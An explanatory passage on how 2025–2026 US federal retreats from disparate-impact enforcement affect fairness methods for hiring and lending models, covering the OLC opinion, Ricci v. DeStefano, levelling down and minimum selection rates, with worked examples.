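The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. As the Justice Department quotes it, the order rejected this kind of liability insofar as it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. In December 2025, the department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional, and that an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose.

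Other agencies have moved in the same direction. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, cited the opinion when it removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. In August, *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reported a retreat at the Federal Trade Commission. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Even on that schedule, the guidelines would still formally be in force in December 2026. The EEOC also said that rescinding them would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them.

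The statute has not changed. The opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation, and it binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private and state-law claims also survive, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to automated systems, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that traditional civil rights law is still one of the few tools for holding employers to account when such systems reject qualified people.

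An employer that trains a hiring model now faces less risk from federal agencies than it did in 2024, but applicants can still sue. The four-fifths ratio has become less persuasive as a fixed limit. The search for a less discriminatory alternative is based on the statute, so it still applies now that the guidelines are gone, though the parties would probably dispute how effective the alternative must be.

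### Using group membership to reduce a disparity

The law also restricts how a company may make a model fairer. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, and Zafar and colleagues warn that this includes using the characteristic to reduce a disparity. Separate group thresholds and the fairness layer both carry that legal risk because they use each person's group to make decisions. A company that can't take the risk has to make the model fairer during training, so the choice between a penalty and a constraint matters more.

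The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled against the department, which lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

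A company that trains a model before anyone applies differs from a department that discards results people have already earned. But the office's argument is about motive, and both a penalty and a constraint on a racial gap are meant to change the balance between groups. If courts accept the argument, switching from one method to the other will not help the company.

### Levelling down

A ratio can improve without any benefit to the group that was behind. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) and criticise fairness methods for encouraging it. The employer that hired 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women could reach a ratio of exactly 0.8 by hiring five fewer men and no more women. The men's rate would fall to 27.5%, and the women's rate would stay at 22%, which is four-fifths of that.

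In the Lehigh experiment, the census model also met its disparate impact limit mainly by giving men fewer positive predictions, with no gain for women. A penalty on the gap between men's and women's positive prediction rates can have the same effect.

A constraint can rule this out by setting minimum selection rates, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose. The employer could require at least 30% for men and 24% for women, which means hiring at least 60 men and 36 women. Zafar and colleagues describe a version for individuals, with extra limits on the loss that stop the fairer classifier from rejecting particular people whom the ordinary one accepted. A penalty on any shortfall could serve the same purpose, but the user would still have to specify the minimum.

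Raising rates can cause many wrong predictions. Without the disparate impact limit, the Lehigh model predicted a high income for 26.8% of men. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing that rate, it would have had to predict a high income for at least 21.4% of women, when only 11.2% had one. At least a tenth of the women would have received a wrong prediction. If the prediction decided who got a loan, some of them would probably have borrowed money they could not repay.

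Minimum rates also rely on being able to add places. A lender can often make more loans, but an employer with 93 vacancies can't hire 96 people. To reach a ratio of 0.8 with 93 places, it would have to hire about 58 men and 35 women, which is two fewer men and two more women than it would otherwise hire.
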